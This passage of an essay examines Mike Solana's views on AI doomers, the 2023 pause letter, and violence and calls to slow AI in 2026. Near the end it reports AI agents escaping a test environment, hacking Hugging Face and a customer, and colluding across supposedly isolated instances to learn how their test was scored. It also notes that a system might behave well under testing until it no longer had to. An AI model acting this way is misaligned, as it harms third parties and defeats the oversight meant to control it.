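As of mid-April 2026, he faced 11 charges, including attempted murder, and a maximum sentence of life in prison. Prosecutors said they might treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

If the allegations are true, Solana was largely right to expect an attack. He had predicted a death and nobody died, but a man who had spent time among people campaigning against AI had apparently decided to kill for the cause. By the standard of Solana's 2023 essay, that man would be one of the few sincere doomers, while the PauseAI members who condemned the attack would not.

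The role of the rhetoric is less clear. According to Mowshowitz, the accused posted 34 messages on the PauseAI server, none of them an explicit call to violence, and had no formal role in the group. Mowshowitz points out that the talk there may have influenced the accused, or the accused may have gone there because he already thought that way. Mowshowitz guesses that the accused was already close to violence and that anxiety about Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, set him off.

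On 21 April, Pirate Wires published an issue titled *Assassination Culture*. Its subtitle called the attempts on Altman's life "a new cultural norm" and said everyone was now at risk. The subtitle leaves open whether there had been one attempt or two. Two days after the first attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near the house, but booked them for negligent discharge, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the incident had no connection to Altman. If political violence has become a norm, doomer rhetoric explains less of it. Mowshowitz similarly observes that threats and violence have risen against both Republicans and Democrats, which requires an explanation unrelated to AI.

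### The dispute over blame

Altman first blamed a magazine investigation of his honesty, which Mowshowitz thought fair and accurate. Hours after the attack, Altman wrote on his blog that someone had warned him an "incendiary article" would make things more dangerous for him, and that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) called the implied connection between the article and the attack unsubstantiated. Altman later said he regretted his choice of words.

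Others blamed people who warn of extinction. According to Mowshowitz, a senior White House official equated talk about the consequences of building superintelligence with incitement to violence. But AI's supporters can also make people afraid of it. The NonZero Newsletter quotes an investor who said Mythos would "wreak havoc" if released, but was content to let whichever company builds such a model decide whether to release it.

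The policy commentator Shoshana Weissmann wrote that "those promoting the idea of AI ending humanity are contributing to this" and that it had to stop. Mowshowitz objects that she gives no argument about whether the idea is true. That matters because silence about a real danger could lead to far more deaths than it prevented, while a false prediction of extinction would frighten people for nothing. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much risk of violence to accept in order to discuss it.

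Mowshowitz accepts part of Solana's warning. He urges doomers to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves or that violence is the inevitable result of not stopping them, even if the speaker thinks these claims are accurate. He would still let people say that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die, because this describes cause and effect without assigning moral blame. A reader replied that causation and blame are hard to separate, since drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they did not intend but could have foreseen. By the same reasoning, doomers would bear some responsibility for violence they could foresee, and the companies would bear some for the harm their own leaders predict.

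Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune (2026) that the attacker was most likely just a disturbed individual. He also saw parallels with the Second Industrial Revolution, when technology changed faster than institutions could adapt and many people became anxious. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, finds that violence against technology has long taken two forms: attacks on infrastructure and companies, and attacks on people who represent technology. Its examples include Vulkangruppe, which sabotaged Tesla in 2024 and burned power cables in Berlin in 2026, leaving thousands without electricity.

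Local opposition to data centers has led to violence too. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center project and left a note that read "no data centers". Mowshowitz predicts that over the next several years most violence connected with worries about AI will be unrelated to fears of extinction.

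## Solana's views on the pause letter and on the risk from AI

Solana's case against the TIME essay hardly applies to the pause letter, which didn't call for airstrikes and which people could sign without expecting AI to kill everyone. He discusses the letter in part of one paragraph, calling it a "widely ridiculed disaster" and a "clown car crash", with fake signatures that at times included Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. He says Gary Marcus implied that a chatbot was to blame for a Belgian man's suicide, then immediately championed the letter, which got a lot of press because Elon Musk had signed it.

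### The fake signatures and the case against a pause

Solana is right that many people ridiculed the letter. The day after it came out, Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that it had drawn a lot of commentary, much of it critical, and little response from the companies concerned.

Solana is also right that some of the signatures were false. Days before his essay, the Future of Life Institute explained that people had "maliciously" added names to the list after the letter leaked. It said it had since improved its checks and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not say how many names had been false, or whose. Solana leaves this explanation out, though it only partly excuses the institute, which had not checked its own list properly while calling for outside audits of AI laboratories. Bengio and Russell really had signed,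 and the false names have no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

Solana describes the proposal less accurately. He calls it "a moratorium on AI research", though it covered only the largest training runs, which very few companies could carry out, and did not affect products already on the market. He also makes Marcus look like the campaign's leader. Marcus did sign, but according to the institute, signatories who had not advised on the draft learned of the letter only when asked to sign. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that many of the signatories were his friends and colleagues, and that many of them probably agreed with each other about little else.

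Solana never explains why a six-month pause would be a bad idea, but Andrew Ng did. On 7 April 2023, he and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held an online discussion called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Ng summarized their objections the following week in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023). He thought the letter exaggerated the harm AI could do. He had already said that only governments could enforce a pause, and now added that their intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation. He also argued that a pause would delay useful products and achieve little, because six months is a short time on the "decades-long journey" to human-level AI.

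Ng's objections are open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute had already offered a precedent relevant to his second. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA because of possible hazards, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they and government experts agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. The precedent is imperfect because AI companies were competing commercially. Yudkowsky agreed with Ng's last objection, that six months was too short, but concluded that the halt should last much longer. The short length is therefore a reason to abandon the idea of a pause only for someone who already thinks the danger is small or distant.

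Ng's complaints also weaken the case for the word "disaster". He said that the proposal got far more attention than it deserved, and that the doomers had done much better than the optimists at framing the debate. The letter could draw attention and shape the debate without persuading its critics.

### From *Demonic* to the 2023 essay

Solana is less optimistic about AI than Ng. He says in his 2023 essay that he had been writing about its risks for about a year and had angered people who expect an AI utopia. But most of the risks he described in his earlier essays did not involve extinction.

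Solana's *Demonic*, published in Pirate Wires in September 2022, begins with the Twitter user Supercomposite, who had asked an image generator for something as unlike her description as possible. When she ran a similar search on the result, she got a haunted-looking woman and gave her a name associated with demonology. Solana takes the story as a sign that people were both excited and afraid, though he does not think that AI had opened a gateway to Hell. He then turns to creative work.

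He was also excited, and expected to train a model on everything he had written and produce in an hour what used to take him ten or twelve. But he asked whether anyone was paying the artists whose work had trained the models, and whether artists could opt out. He also worried that culture would stop developing, because talented people would not enter a field where a machine did adequate work for a thousandth of the price, and the machines would go on imitating what people had made decades before. He thought the people building AI deserved parades, but ended by advising them to "tread forward with some caution".

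About four months later, Solana wrote about AI's effects on society as a whole in *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*. He thought the AI of the time was nowhere near advanced enough to create a paradise or a catastrophe by accident. He expected a confusing future that would be good for some people and bad for others, because nobody in the field had "any kind of coherent plan for the technology beyond its development". He added that most of the companies had not even stated a business goal.

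His main example is the law. Cheap robot lawyers would be an obvious good, because everyone could afford representation. But a model learns to interpret the law from earlier interpretations, and somebody has to choose which ones. Solana sees no way to reconcile the judicial philosophies of Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Ketanji Brown Jackson, so a human would have to decide between them even if a machine officially issued the ruling. He expects that AI that moderates social media, teaches children or decides who lives in a car crash would also look impartial while the people who programmed it were in charge.

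He concludes from this that AI centralizes power. Large models are so expensive that a handful of people control them, and "the only alignment that matters" is between the values of those people and everyone else's. He sets aside the technical problem of aligning AI itself because even the most ardent doomsayers put annihilation some way off. Earlier in the essay, though, he jokes that, going by Yudkowsky's latest remarks, we have "at least five years or so". If making a superintelligence safe could take thirty years, as Yudkowsky thought, people with only five would have to work on both problems at once. The problems are also connected, because solving the technical one would give a company more of the power Solana fears, which it can't have without controlling its AI.

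Solana could have built an argument against the pause letter on this concern. Pausing the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 would have left OpenAI with the strongest model for six months, though its rivals could have used the time to catch up. He doesn't discuss either possibility.

In his 2023 essay, Solana concedes more than he had before. He writes that the doomers' broad critique, that it is "both dangerous and stupid" to produce something fundamentally incomprehensible, resonates with him. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would be unpredictable, whereas in *Rorschach* he had used that point against people who fear AI.

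### The call for transparency

Having conceded this, Solana asks for "a lot more transparency from the people actually building AI". He wants to know their concrete goals and long-term strategy, and he suspects that they don't have much of either. He had made the same complaint in *Chaos*. The complaint is reasonable, but a company could publish its entire strategy and still not understand how its model works, so this transparency would not remove the danger he had just conceded. The pause letter came closer to addressing that danger when it called for outside audits and for research to make AI systems easier to interpret.

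He also doesn't say how to get companies to disclose more. *Demonic* gives a reason to doubt they would do so voluntarily. Solana noted there that, of the three big image generators, only Stability AI's Stable Diffusion had been built openly. He called this commendable, but said it had exposed the company to the first furious backlash from artists. Other companies could easily have concluded that it was safer to say less.

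Solana cites the companies' secrecy to argue against Yudkowsky, who by his own admission had no special insight into what OpenAI was building and was "just playing with the same chatbot" as everyone else. This is a good reason to distrust any date Yudkowsky gives for the end of the world, but it matters less to his main argument, about what would happen if anyone built a superintelligence with present methods. Solana had no inside knowledge either, so he was in no better position to judge that the danger was remote.

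### What would count as evidence

Solana says all we know to exist is "a very powerful mirror, trained on human language". He says it can do most legal work, and he is fine with that. He would change his mind if someone showed him "real evidence of actual, impending, literal apocalypse", but he does not say what such evidence would look like.

If Solana is waiting for a demonstration that AI can cause an apocalypse, on Yudkowsky's view that demonstration will come too late, because nobody would survive the first critical failure to learn from it.

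Yudkowsky's argument shows that a lack of past disasters is not reassuring, but it gives no reason to expect this disaster. Someone could make the same argument about any invention that might kill everyone the first time it went wrong. Believers in the danger still need other evidence, such as a calculation like the one the physicists made about the atmosphere, or warning signs in weaker systems. Solana's wording is compatible with both, since an "impending" apocalypse has not happened yet. The dispute is over whether such signs will appear while people can still act on them, and whether they would reveal what a much smarter system would do, since a system that understood the tests might behave well until it no longer had to.

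Solana also sets a standard of evidence only for bombing, the most extreme response. It makes sense to demand very strong evidence before bombing a nuclear power, but a six-month pause or an outside audit is far less drastic, and a much smaller risk can justify it. He more or less accepts this when he asks for transparency without waiting for proof of an apocalypse. By the same reasoning, he needed to show that a pause would do too much harm to be justified by the risk he had conceded, and Ng's objections would have helped him do so.

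### The evidence and the calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, reported that they also breached a customer of a second technology company. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a stronger unreleased model, and counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. But an independent investigation published in August by the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test they were taking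 was scored.

"Mirror" is no longer a good description of systems that break into other companies' computers without being told to, even though this was not an apocalypse and the agents' apparent motive had nothing to do with killing anyone. Either side of the argument about evidence can cite the break-in. People survived the failure and could study it, which suggests that warnings may come before a catastrophe. But it also shows that agents escaped the control of one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, and nobody knows whether the next failure will be as small.

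The people asking for a slowdown have also changed, and now include AI company insiders, to whom Solana's complaint that Yudkowsky was an outsider with a chatbot does not apply. When the pause letter came out, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2023) only that it was helpful for people to begin debating different approaches to safety. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, described what followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would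 cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing development, and warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

In November, Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to place outside evaluators inside their companies. This provides some of the transparency Solana wanted, though he had asked about goals and strategy, and the evaluators mostly examine safety. Both companies can redact parts of what the evaluators publish.

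Franzen was not persuaded that AI would kill everyone. He was more worried that some people would use it to oppress, hurt and kill others, which is close to what Solana had argued in *Chaos*.
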